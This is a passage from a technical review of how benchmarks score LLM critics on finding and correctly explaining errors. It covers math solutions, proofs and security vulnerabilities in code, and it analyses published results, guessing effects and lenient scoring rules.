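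The critic has to list every section that contains an error. He and colleagues calculated an F1 score for each chain from the precision and recall of that list, then averaged the scores across chains. GPT-4-turbo did best, with an F1 of 40.8. On average, 37% of the sections it listed contained an error. The reasoning models of the time had no advantage, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring 28.4 and o1-preview 27.0.

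A verdict-only score would be nearly useless here, because He and colleagues selected chains that were likely to contain errors. They also sorted the critics' failures by cause. Only 8.8% of GPT-4o's failures came from assuming that a chain had no errors, so it was evidently willing to object, but it often objected to the wrong thing. The other 91.2% were a mix that included objections to sound reasoning and mistakes about the location or type of an error.

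He and colleagues also measured how much results change when a critic must identify the first error rather than any error. GPT-4-turbo identified the first error in 57.0% of the chains and at least one error in 69.2%. For GPT-4o the figures were 36.9% and 50.9%. Some critiques that fail a first-error test have therefore found a real error later in the chain.

A correct location is weaker evidence that the critic found the error when the sections are long. A DeltaBench section contains almost nine steps on average, so a critic can name the right section while objecting to a harmless line in it. Smaller units would make this rarer, but critics would more often narrowly miss the right unit, and labeling would cost more. DeltaBench already cost about $15 per chain.

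### The right step with the wrong cause

A critic can locate an error exactly and still explain it wrongly. In one MR-GSM8K problem, Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per guest, because a quarter of guests don't show up. She needs 16 × 0.75 = 12 bags, which cost $24 at $2 each. One solution calculates the 12 bags correctly, but in step 4 it adds the no-show fraction of 0.25 to the 12 bags and gets $24.50.

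Claude 3 Sonnet correctly rejected the solution and correctly placed the error in step 4, which earns full marks under a verdict-and-location score. But its explanation was wrong. It claimed that the solution should have subtracted 0.25 from the number of guests before multiplying by 0.75. This would give 11.8 bags, and it confuses a fraction of the guests with a number of guests. The 0.75 bags per guest already allows for the no-shows, so the solution should have left the fraction out.

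Zeng and colleagues also had people grade the causes that models gave in one set of results. GPT-4 named the right step in 823 flawed solutions but gave a wrong cause in 146 of them, or 18%. Among the solutions where they named the right step, Claude 2 gave a wrong cause in 44% and GPT-3.5 in 59%. Naming the right step was therefore a fairly good sign that the strongest model had also found the cause, but a poor one for the weaker models. All of these models are long outdated, and grade-school solutions have short steps. A single step in a proof may contain a whole paragraph of argument, which gives a critic more ways to name the right step but misidentify the error in it.

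### Harmless slips and late symptoms

The first error in a solution may not be the one that makes it fail. Suppose a proof misstates a constant in step 2 but never uses it, then divides by zero in step 7. Under a first-error score, a critic that objects to the constant gets credit, while one that identifies the division by zero gets none. Zeng and colleagues partly avoided this by telling annotators to ignore harmless redundant steps. Zheng and colleagues defined errors more broadly, to include missing conditions and justifications. Annotating the whole proof and recording each error's effect on the result deals with the problem more fully.

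The opposite difficulty arises when an early error derails the reasoning but only becomes visible later. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* gives a medical example in which the task is to explain what is damaging the pancreatic cells of a ten-year-old boy with type 1 diabetes. Step 2 of the reasoning introduces an unsupported cause. Steps 3 and 4 add plausible facts about genes and the immune system, and step 5 refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug. A method that checks each step against the ones before it identified step 5 as the error, but the labeled error is step 2.

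The paper proposes having a model check whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether the next step can rest on it. If the answers disagree, the model breaks that passage into smaller pieces and checks again. It then lists up to five suspect steps, rewrites each one, and tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency. *GPRM* (2026) applies a related idea to a model trained to judge steps, which takes into account whether later steps make reasonable use of the one under review.

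Looking ahead seems to help most when an error can affect many later steps. On an arithmetic task with an adjustable number of stages, the forward-only method scored 99.4 on the smallest problems and the new method scored 98.4, but on the largest problems the forward-only method scored 46.6 and the new method 56.5. On the medical reasoning, the new method raised the share of errors that Qwen2.5-32B located from 27.6% to 40.0%. It also raised the share of sound reasoning that the model rejected from 18.2% to 28.9%, so part of the gain may come from the model objecting more often. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on the GSM8K part of *ProcessBench*, the new method located two more errors out of 207.

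The medical labels also need careful interpretation, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and counted the step where they inserted each one as the first error. A critic that points to step 5 has still found a real and serious mistake. Whether its explanation is right depends on the purpose of the critique. The explanation is enough for a reader who wants to know whether to trust the reasoning, but a reader who wants to repair the reasoning has to go back to step 2.

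### Labels taken from final answers

Expert labels are expensive, so many benchmarks instead label a solution sound if its final answer is right. This penalises a critic that notices faulty reasoning behind a right answer, even if its explanation is correct. *ProcessBench* lets readers estimate this penalty because Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions with right answers, 200 from GSM8K and 500 from each of the other sources.

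The last column is for a hypothetical critic that rejects every solution with a wrong step and accepts all the others. It shows the balanced F1 the critic's verdicts would get if the labels came only from final answers, assuming that every wrong answer comes from a wrong step.

| Source of problems | Right answers with a wrong step | Score of a perfect critic |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 98.2 |
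| MATH | 18.8% | 89.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 80.8 |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 65.0 |

When Omni-MATH solutions are labeled by their final answers, a critic that always finds the error would appear to reject more than half of the sound ones. A critic that ignored the reasoning, solved each problem correctly and compared the answers would score 100. On hard problems, a critic that never looks for the error can therefore rank above one that always finds it. The exact percentages apply to the twelve models that wrote the solutions, and other models may make fewer errors on the way to a correct answer.

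The same labels can affect critics through training. Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, often learn from automatic labels. Math-Shepherd, for example, rates a step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer. It averaged 31.5 on *ProcessBench*, and two later models trained in roughly the same way scored 28.4 and 26.6. A model that Zheng and colleagues trained on human step labels scored 56.5. The models differ in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. But Zheng and colleagues point out that the automatic method gives a good rating to a faulty step that still leads to the right answer, and that such steps are most common on the hardest problems. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports a very low *ProcessBench* score for a model trained on inferred step labels, and attributes it to the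 difficulty of inferring reliable labels.

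## Scoring explanations of errors in mathematical proofs

A critic can name the right step and still explain the error wrongly, so a better test compares its explanation with an expert's. Kong and colleagues built such a test, VerifierBench, as the part of *AdvancedMathBench* that evaluates critics. It contains 888 model-written proofs, each with an expert's record of its errors.

The problems come from university course exams, doctoral qualifying exams, a student mathematics contest and textbooks. Kong and colleagues wanted proofs that look plausible, so they had Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a fairly small open model, check each proof several times and dropped the ones it judged easily. The results therefore describe difficult cases, and critics would probably do better on an ordinary mix of proofs. The selection also puts Intern-S2-Preview-35B at a disadvantage as one of the eleven critics tested,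 because it faces proofs on which its verdicts had already varied.

### Fatal and recoverable errors

For each proof, an expert recorded the first fatal error, any recoverable errors before it, and a comment explaining what is wrong. The experts did not have to list errors after the first fatal one, since that error already invalidates the proof. They could see model-written assessments of the proof but were told not to trust them by default.

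One proof is meant to show that the circle is the shortest smooth closed curve enclosing a given area. It correctly shows that a shortest curve must have constant curvature and therefore be a circle. In step 9, it concludes that the circle is the shortest curve, but it never shows that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest whole number, because every whole number above 1 has a larger square, so only 1 could be the largest. The expert marked step 9 as fatal.

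Step 5 of the same proof contains a recoverable error. The proof defines a vector pointing to one side of the curve, then uses a curvature formula meant for a vector pointing to the other side. This flips a sign, but the curvature is still constant and the argument is unaffected.

VerifierBench counts a proof as sound only if the expert found no errors of either kind. Even if the circle proof had established that a shortest curve exists, the sign error in step 5 would still make it flawed, and a critic that accepted it would be scored as wrong. "Flawed" therefore includes some proofs that do establish their result, which makes some acceptances look worse than they are.

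### From a list of errors to a score

The critic receives the problem and the proof but no reference solution. It writes an assessment and a list of specific errors. An empty list counts as an acceptance, and a list with at least one substantive error counts as a rejection.

A second model, gpt-oss-120b, then grades the critique. Kong and colleagues told it to treat the expert's record as the truth and not to judge the proof afresh, a task on which it agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time. An item on the critic's list matches the expert's record only if it points to a step that the expert marked, gives materially the same reason, and has support in the text of the proof. The grader then assigns one of four levels, each with a fixed credit:

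| Level | What the critic did with a flawed proof | Credit | Example from the circle proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Found the first fatal error and every recoverable error before it, with no material false complaint | 1 | Names the missing existence argument and the sign |
| Basic match | Found the first fatal error, but missed a recoverable one or added a few minor false complaints | 0.75 | Names only the missing existence argument |
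| Poor match | Rejected the proof but missed the first fatal error, or obscured it with false complaints | 0.5 | Names only the sign, or invents a flaw |
| Wrong polarity | Accepted the proof | 0 | Lists no errors |

If a flawed proof has only recoverable errors, the level depends on how many the critic found. For a sound proof, the critic gets 1 for accepting it and 0 for rejecting it.

A critic that rejects the circle proof for an invented reason earns half a point, which is a compromise between scoring the verdict alone and scoring the verdict and explanation jointly.

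The VerifierBench rules give half credit for a correct verdict with a wrong explanation, which is generous for some critiques. *ProofVerifier* (2026) prints one that goes back and forth over whether to write "True" or "False", states that it will find one error, and mentions several steps without explaining what is wrong with them. It ends with a general list of invalid assumptions and computational mistakes. The proof is flawed, so the verdict is correct, and the critique would get half credit even if none of its complaints matched the real error.

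### Results for eleven critics

Kong and colleagues call their verdict-only scores "Rough" and the scores that include the explanation "Meta-Verification". Each model assessed every proof four times, and the table gives the averages.

| Model | Sound proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs rejected (%) | Credit on flawed proofs (%) | Balanced F1, verdicts only | Balanced F1, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
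| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.5-high | 78.4 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 76.0 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 50.3 | 70.9 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.5 | 55.2 | 43.0 | 68.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 50.8 | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
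| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 30.7 | 55.0 | 46.4 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

When scoring includes the explanation, the average score on flawed proofs falls by 12.3 points and the average balanced F1 falls by 9.0. On flawed proofs, GPT-5.5-high's score falls the most, by 20.2 points, and Claude Opus 4.8's falls the least, by 2.9.

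The ranking barely changes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro moves from third place to first, and Opus 4.8 moves from last to ninth, ahead of the two models that had narrowly beaten it on verdicts. The other models keep their order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lead of 0.2 points over GPT-5.5-xhigh is far too small to matter. The error counts that Kong and colleagues report suggest that there are only about 420 flawed proofs, so the choice of proofs alone gives each rejection rate a standard error of more than 2 points. On this benchmark, verdict-only scores were good enough for choosing between most of the critics, but they overstated how well every critic performed.

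Accepting a sound proof earns full credit, so a model's score on sound proofs should be the same under both methods, but Opus 4.8's score falls from 96.4% to 93.8%. Perhaps some of its critiques listed a small issue while still calling the proof correct, and the grader treated them as rejections. If the same thing happened on flawed proofs, the grader gave some acceptances credit as rejections, and the fall of 2.9 points understates how much poor explanations lowered the model's score.

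### How many rejections had a wrong explanation

A correct rejection can lose a quarter or half a point for its explanation, so the share of rejections with wrong explanations can't be calculated from the drop in score alone. For every 100 flawed proofs, GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 73.3 and earned 55.1 points, a loss of 18.2. If the whole loss came from poor matches, which lose half a point each, there were 36.4 of them, and about half of the correct rejections missed or obscured the fatal error. But 72.8 basic matches, at a quarter of a point each, would produce the same loss, and nearly every rejection would then have identified the fatal error with an explanation that was merely incomplete or slightly cluttered.

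The averages narrow the possible share of poor matches more for some models than for others. If Opus 4.8's figures are taken at face value, at most 15% of its correct rejections were poor matches. For GPT-5.5-high, the share must lie between 9% and 55%. A table showing how often each model reached each of the four levels would give the exact shares.

### What guessing explains

The guessing formula can also estimate how many flaws the critics found, using only their verdicts. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 73.3% of flawed proofs and 21.1% of sound ones, so the formula gives *d* = (0.733 − 0.211) / 0.789, or 66.2%. By this estimate, the remaining 7.1 percentage points of its 73.3% rejection rate came from guessing.

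If every real find earned a full point and every guess earned half a point, GPT-5.5-xhigh would have earned 66.2 + 7.1 / 2, or 69.7 points, but it earned only 55.1. The next table gives the same calculation for five of the models. The two middle columns are estimates from the published rates, not results that Kong and colleagues reported.

| Model | Sound proofs rejected (%) | Flaws found, by the formula (%) | Credit predicted (%) | Credit earned (%) |
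|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 21.1 | 66.2 | 69.7 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9 | 62.4 | 66.5 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1 | 47.7 | 56.3 | 50.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 6.0 | 45.7 | 47.4 | 39.1 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 3.6 | 35.6 | 36.7 | 35.0 |

Comparing the formula's estimate directly with the credit earned would be misleading, because half credit for wrong explanations raises every model's score. This may explain why GPT-5.2 earned 50.8 points even though, by the formula's estimate, it found only 47.7% of the flaws. For the same reason, the close match between the two numbers for Opus 4.8, 35.6 and 35.0, is not good evidence for the guessing model.

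Across all eleven models, guessing would account for an average of 3.3 of the 12.3 points lost, or about a quarter. The other nine points must have another cause.

### Incomplete and overstrict explanations

Much of the remaining loss could come from critiques that found the fatal error but scored below an exact match. For GPT-5.5-xhigh, this would explain all of the remaining loss if those critiques averaged 0.78 points, barely more than the 0.75 for a basic match. For GPT-5.5-high, the average would have to be 0.75, which would mean that almost none of them were exact matches.

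An exact match is a demanding standard. A critic that explains perfectly why the circle proof fails still loses a quarter of a point if it doesn't mention the harmless sign in step 5. Few readers would call that explanation wrong, and it would help the prover repair the argument.

Needless complaints can also prevent an exact match, and GPT-5.5-xhigh was prone to them. Kong and colleagues classified 95 sound proofs that it rejected, and found that it had been too strict in 94 cases. This category covers rejections for skipping a conventional step, using an equivalent convention or having a harmless flaw in presentation. For example, a critic might reject a valid stability argument for using a standard linear approximation without rederiving it. A critic that does this to sound proofs presumably also adds false complaints to the real one when a proof is flawed.

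Under the guessing model, each false rejection counts as an invented flaw, but most of GPT-5.5-xhigh's false rejections exaggerated the importance of a real omission. On a flawed proof, such an objection gives the right verdict and identifies a real omission, but doesn't explain why the proof fails. In 5 of its 17 false rejections, the weaker Intern-S2-Preview-35B instead mistook an equivalent formulation for an error. For example, it rejected a proof for building a certain family of sets from closed intervals rather than open ones, although both give the same family.

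Overstrictness doesn't explain all the results. Opus 4.8 rarely rejected sound proofs and would need an average of 0.95 points per find, which fits. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also rejected few sound proofs and would need only 0.82, while GPT-5.2 rejected the most and would need 0.88. Some of the loss probably comes from critics that detected a problem but misidentified it, or that reacted to surface cues. Average scores can't distinguish those cases from incomplete explanations.

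### Which flaws the critics accepted

Kong and colleagues also classified the errors in the flawed proofs that two of the models accepted. GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 112 flawed proofs. The most common error, in 51 of them, was an unjustified leap, where the proof asserts a significant claim without adequate support. Another 15 had calculation errors, and 14 had incomplete arguments. Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted 251 flawed proofs, and unjustified leaps were again the most common error, in 100 of them.

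In 11 of the 112 proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted, the error was a wrong cross-reference, such as attributing an equation to step 4 when steps 2 and 3 had established it. The mathematics in these proofs is otherwise correct. A critic that overlooks such an error has missed an error the expert listed but may have judged the argument correctly.

Models that were good at writing proofs were not always good at checking them. On the companion test of proof writing, Opus 4.8 scored 59.0 on undergraduate problems, second only to GPT-5.5-xhigh, and gpt-oss-120b scored 20.5. As critics, Opus 4.8 and gpt-oss-120b each rejected about 38% of the flawed proofs. A critic has to find the gap in a flawed proof's argument. It can't solve the problem and compare answers, as it could with a grade-school problem, because the statement to be proved is given.

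### A stricter count

*When Verification Fails* (2026) shows how much scoring verdicts alone can overstate a model's ability to check solutions to problems with final answers. The problems come from AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Rejecting a wrong solution for a wrong or unrelated reason is called a "lucky catch" and counts as an error.

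With the baseline method, only 30 of 117 correct rejections on AIME and 19 of 75 on GPQA identified the actual error. About three quarters of the correct rejections in each set were lucky. Based on the published counts, the verdicts alone were 69% accurate on AIME and 60% on GPQA, but accuracy drops to 25.5% and 31.3% when lucky rejections count as errors. A different checking method raised the share of correct rejections with a valid reason only slightly, to 29% on AIME and 27% on GPQA.

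Guessing explains a small part of the gap between correct verdicts and correct explanations. On AIME, the model rejected 117 of 173 wrong solutions and 6 of 27 correct ones, so the formula gives an estimate that it found 58% of the errors, but it identified 17%. On GPQA, the estimate is 33% and the model identified 15%. The AIME estimate is rough because there were few correct solutions, but the small sample can't explain such a large difference. As with the grade-school problems, the model may often have noticed that an answer was wrong without finding out why.

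These figures show that a strict joint score can fall much further below a verdict-only score than the 12.3 points on VerifierBench. They do not transfer directly to proofs, because the tasks and scoring rules differ.

### Other ways of scoring proof critics

Grading each reported error separately avoids reducing a whole critique to one of four levels. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) has GPT-5.5 compare a critic's list with errors that expert referees found. For each known error, the grader first identifies the specific defect that makes the proof fail, then decides which items on the critic's list identify the same defect. These matches show how many of the known errors the critic found and how many of its complaints were justified. A critic with one perfect explanation and four false complaints could do well on the first measure but would do badly on the second.

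The grader has to treat the referees' list as complete, so a critique earns no credit for a real error that the experts missed. The VerifierBench grader treats the expert's record the same way, up to the first fatal error. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the meta-verifier instead assesses whether the reported issues exist and whether they justify the score. This could credit an unrecorded error, but it depends on how well the meta-verifier can check the mathematics.

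Many other tests of proof checking don't score the stated reason. *FaithSieve* (2026) reports one accuracy for verdicts and another that also requires identifying the first wrong step, defined as the earliest step that makes the proof unreliable. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) likewise tests whether critics catch mistakes in individual steps, using open-ended problems at the limit of what models can solve.

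*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely a model's marks agree with those of experts on proofs from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Its best method treats grading as a choice among the possible marks and improves on an earlier grader by 26.4% on a standard measure of agreement. A method can improve on this measure by choosing marks more accurately, even if its explanations of what is wrong with each proof do not improve.

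Counting the errors that a critic reports does not show whether they are real. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) sorts 4,547 issues from 1,878 rejections by type and classifies 44.4% as hidden premises, 24.6% as misapplied theorems and 14.9% as fabricated citations. As the paper cautions, these figures describe what the system reported, and nobody independently confirmed the issues.

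The same paper shows that an automated system can decline to approve an argument without examining it. In a trial on 100 problems, 88 runs finished, and 60 of those ended because the system failed to translate the argument into a valid formal version. In 52 of the 60, the argument never reached the model meant to judge it. If such an argument were flawed, a verdict-only score that treated the refusal as a rejection would mark the system correct.

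## Scoring explanations of security flaws in code

A security vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone misuse a program. When developers repair one in an open-source project, they usually leave a public record that includes a description of the flaw, the discussion around it, and the patch, or change to the code. A benchmark can compare a critic's explanation of the flaw with the cause documented in this record. It can also test the critic on the patched program, which is nearly identical but no longer has the flaw, so the critic should accept it.

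*LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) includes a short program that replaces certain characters in a text with longer codes. The program stores the result in a block of memory with room for four characters for each one in the original text. But the code for an ampersand has five characters, so a text with many ampersands doesn't fit. A version of Google's PaLM 2 correctly called the program vulnerable, but claimed that it never checks the length of the text, which it does. A programmer who relied on this explanation would add a redundant length check and leave the flaw in place.

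Ullah and colleagues were early in scoring such explanations separately from verdicts. Their benchmark, SecLLMHolmes, has 228 pieces of code, some vulnerable and some patched, each with an explanation of about 100 words by a security expert. They counted a model's explanation as correct if it passed at least two of three tests: overlap in wording, similarity between numerical representations of the two texts, and an evaluation by GPT-4. The first two tests can favor an explanation that uses the right vocabulary but gives the wrong cause, since a false complaint about a buffer also mentions buffers and lengths. The eight models tested often gave incorrect reasons even when they correctly identified a vulnerability.

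### Causes outside the function

A critic given only one function may lack the information to explain a flaw. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, describe a function that stores a message's length as a type of number that cannot exceed 65,535. With longer messages the number wraps around, and the program reserves too little memory. GPT-4o correctly called the function vulnerable, but it attributed the flaw to a line that reads the first 12 bytes of a message without checking that there are 12. According to Li and colleagues, the message is guaranteed to have at least 12 bytes.

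GPT-4o also rejected the patched version. It objected that the memory allocation function might fail and return nothing, which the next line would not handle. In this project, that function stops the whole program if it fails, but GPT-4o had not seen its code, so the objection was reasonable.

Li and colleagues built CORRECT, a set of 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions from 364 projects, with the relevant code from elsewhere in each project. On a selection of 400 pairs, the best of 13 models, DeepSeek-R1, was 67% accurate. The models also had help from the prompt, which described the type of weakness to look for and marked the lines that might be involved. An explanation counted as correct if the real cause was anywhere among the causes it listed, so models weren't penalized for adding false ones.

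### From verdict and explanation to an outcome

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Vulnerability Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested ten models on 228 samples, made up of 114 vulnerabilities and their patched versions. The models ranged from small open ones to Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They ran each model on every sample with two prompts, for a total of 4,560 outputs. The basic prompt gave the code and its context, and the guided prompt also named a type of weakness and asked whether the code contained it.

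In one output, a model correctly labeled the code vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a call to `sprintf`, a function that writes formatted text into a buffer. The real flaw was a call to `strncpy`, which copies text up to a set length. The model praised that call, so a programmer who trusted the report would rewrite the wrong line.

To catch such cases, Lu and colleagues had GPT-5 write a report on each vulnerability from its public description, the developers' discussions and the patch. Two of the researchers annotated the cases in which GPT-5 had low confidence or could not reconcile its sources. They also audited 100 reports in which GPT-5 had resolved any conflicts between sources, and the evidence supported the stated cause in all 100. The reference annotations are therefore mostly a model's summary of what the developers wrote, rather than an expert's analysis. GPT-5 also decided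 whether each critic's explanation matched the report, and the researchers found few errors when they checked a sample of its decisions.

The label, the verdict and the explanation together determine the outcome:

| Code | Verdict | Explanation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Matches the documented cause | Flaw found |
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Names a different cause | Flaw missed |
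| Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Not needed | Flaw missed |
| Patched | Not vulnerable | Not needed | Correct acceptance |
| Patched | Vulnerable | Claims that the repaired flaw is still there | False rejection |
| Patched | Vulnerable | Leaves out the repaired flaw, or recognises the repair | Correct acceptance |

The `sprintf` report falls in the second row, so it counts the same as noticing no problem at all. VerifierBench is less strict and would give it half credit. Lu and colleagues calculate an F1 score from these outcomes, counting "flaw found" as success, and compare it with the ordinary F1 for verdicts.

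The leading models had F1 scores of about 60–65 for verdicts and 29–50 when the explanation also had to match. Even the verdict scores are poor. Half of the samples are vulnerable, so a critic that labeled every sample vulnerable would score 66.7. Across all ten models, 2,394 of the 4,560 verdicts (52.5%) were correct, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Scores were much higher on SVEN, an older set of vulnerabilities whose samples come with less surrounding code. On 114 samples from it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached an F1 of 69.6 with a simple prompt and the explanation required. In an exploratory test, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which could search a project for relevant code, scored 78.5 and 81.4. The low scores on the main set therefore don't apply to every kind of code or to critics that can search for relevant code.

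### What the 30.3% counts

Lu and colleagues report that 725 of the 2,394 correct verdicts, or 30.3%, had a wrong explanation. (The figure was 36.4% in an earlier version of the study.) The share was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% with the guided prompt, which names the type of weakness. The guided prompt raised the number of correct verdicts only from 1,172 to 1,222, but cut the number with wrong explanations from 406 to 319, as one would expect from a prompt that supplies part of the explanation.

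The 30.3% understates how often a correct rejection had a wrong explanation, because the 2,394 correct verdicts it is based on include acceptances of patched code, which has no flaw to explain. With each prompt, ten models judged 114 vulnerable samples, producing 1,140 outputs. They gave 1,172 correct verdicts with one prompt and 1,222 with the other, so some of these must have been about patched code.

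Lu and colleagues don't report the share for correct rejections alone, but their figures for Grok-4 allow an estimate. It gave 128 correct verdicts and 100 wrong ones on the 228 samples, and 39 of the correct verdicts had a wrong explanation, which is 30.5%. If *T* is the number of vulnerable samples it rejected, then its F1 for verdicts is

F1 = 2*T* / (2*T* + 100).

*T* is 75 if the F1 is 60, and about 93 if the F1 is 65. The outcome table implies that all 39 wrong explanations were about vulnerable code. If so, between 42% and 52% of Grok-4's correct rejections had a wrong explanation. The share would be lower if some of the 39 were about patched code, which is possible because the study also graded explanations of patched code when it compared pairs.

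Across all ten models, the share of correct rejections with a wrong explanation could vary widely. Assuming again that all the wrong explanations were about vulnerable code, the share would be 61% if half of the correct verdicts were rejections, and 32% even if the models had rejected every vulnerable sample.

"Wrong" here means only that the explanation didn't match the documented cause. As with the proofs, a critic gets no credit for finding a real flaw that is missing from the record. The published figures don't show how often this happened.

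### Complaints about patched code

The last row of the outcome table is lenient. A critic that calls patched code vulnerable is scored as having accepted it if the complaint is about something other than the repaired flaw. Lu and colleagues argue that such a critic may have noticed another concern and has raised no false alarm about the flaw under test. This is a fair point, because a patch repairs one flaw and the rest of the program may contain others. But the rule also gives credit to a critic that invents a different flaw.

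Suppose a critic finds the documented cause in 50 of 100 vulnerable programs and rejects 40 of the 100 patched versions, 20 of them for reasons unrelated to the documented cause. If all 40 count as false rejections, its F1 is 52.6. The lenient rule leaves out the 20 unrelated rejections, which raises its F1 to 58.8. The increase is the same whether or not those 20 complaints are true.

The rule made little difference overall in this study. The published counts imply it applied to at most 45 outputs. By the estimate above, Grok-4 alone wrongly rejected 61 to 79 patched samples, so most false rejections must still have counted as false rejections.

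CORRECT has a similar lenient rule and a strict one that tries to settle the doubt. Under the strict rule, if a critic rejects patched code for an unrelated reason, Li and colleagues tell it to disregard that complaint and look again, for up to four rounds. They record a false rejection if it then reports that the repaired flaw is still there, and a correct acceptance otherwise. This prevents a conspicuous but irrelevant complaint from hiding the critic's verdict on the repair. It still doesn't penalise the critic for the irrelevant complaint, which a programmer would have to read and investigate.

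The two studies label these cases in opposite ways. For patched code, Li and colleagues mark an explanation as true when it reports the repaired flaw, which makes the output a false rejection. Lu and colleagues mark an explanation as a match when it does not report that flaw.

### Judging both versions

Pairing a vulnerable program with its patched version makes guessing much easier to detect. The two often differ by only a few lines, so an invented complaint about their shared code should appear about equally often in critiques of both, as the guessing formula assumes.

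Lu and colleagues counted how often a model's explanations were right for both the vulnerable and patched versions of the same code. The model had to identify the cause of the vulnerability in the first and recognise that the second was safe. Even Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 did this for fewer than 30% of the pairs.

Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, report a similar weakness in more recent models. They used 64 pairs from SVEN in which the original program uses memory after releasing it, a flaw called use after free. Two security experts read each answer from four models. The next table gives percentages, and the two middle columns follow from the published accuracy and false rejection rates:

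| Model | Rejected both versions | Right on both | Wrong on both | Named the right type of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 25 | 5 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 | 23 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 22 | 4 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 58 | 8 | 16 | 3 |

A critic that couldn't tell the versions apart would be right on both about as often as it was wrong on both. The first three models were right on both several times as often as they were wrong on both, so their verdicts carried some information about the flaw. But they were right on both versions more often than they named the right type of flaw. GPT-5.5, for example, judged both versions correctly in a quarter of the pairs but named the right type for only 16% of the vulnerable functions. So correct verdicts on both versions don't show that a critic can explain the flaw. The comparison is rough, because a critic could describe the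 flaw correctly under another name and because a single pair changes a percentage by 1.6 points.

According to the abstract of the same study, about 60% of correct vulnerability verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The detailed results don't include this figure. The nearest number is 61%, the share of Sonnet 5's claims about outside knowledge (such as previously reported vulnerabilities) that were wrong. Depending on the model, 19% to 34% of answers contained claims about unseen code or project conventions that the experts could not verify.

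### Rewritten programs

If a critic understands why a program is vulnerable, its explanation should stay the same after code changes that don't affect the flaw. Lu and colleagues tested this on programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of short artificial examples. They marked the lines responsible for each flaw, then rewrote other parts of the program using 26 kinds of change that preserved its behaviour. Each rewritten program had to compile, and at least two of three language models had to classify its behaviour as unchanged.

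The F1 scores below require a correct explanation:

| Model | Basic prompt, original | Basic prompt, rewritten | Guided prompt, original | Guided prompt, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.1 | 72.1 | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 71.1 |
| Grok-4 | 69.2 | 23.6 | 92.8 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 22.9 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
| Average of all ten models | 53.5 | 26.8 | 62.0 | 47.5 |

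Under the basic prompt, the average score fell by 26.7 points, which halved it. Lu and colleagues incorrectly describe this as a fall of 26.7%. Under the guided prompt, the average fell by 14.5 points, or 23%. One model, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored higher on the rewritten programs with the guided prompt, rising from 51.5 to 57.8.

The published rates imply that there were about 50 vulnerable programs before the rewriting and 52 after, so the two sets may not correspond exactly, but this can't explain why the scores fell by half. More importantly, the models may have seen the original programs in training, since the collection is public. If so, rewriting would stop them from relying on memory, and the lower scores would be more realistic. The scores also fall when a model changes its verdict, so the drop doesn't show that explanations suffered more than verdicts.

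Renaming functions and variables or adding library functions can change a model's verdict. When Ullah and colleagues made these changes, PaLM 2 gave incorrect answers in 26% of cases and GPT-4 in 17%. In some of these programs, a safe function had the word "vulnerable" in its name, or a function with a dangerous reputation was used safely. A critic that relies on surface cues would fail on such code.

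### Checking an explanation against the code

Most vulnerable code that a critic meets has no documented cause yet, so Hu and colleagues check an explanation against the code and against itself. In their example, a function removes an entry from a data store. If nothing else is using the entry, the function frees its memory and then writes the entry's name to a log, which means reading the freed memory. A model correctly identified the flaw as a use-after-free but wrongly explained that an earlier step had already freed the entry. An outdated comment suggests this, but the code of that step shows otherwise. The same comment misled a second model that reviewed the explanation.

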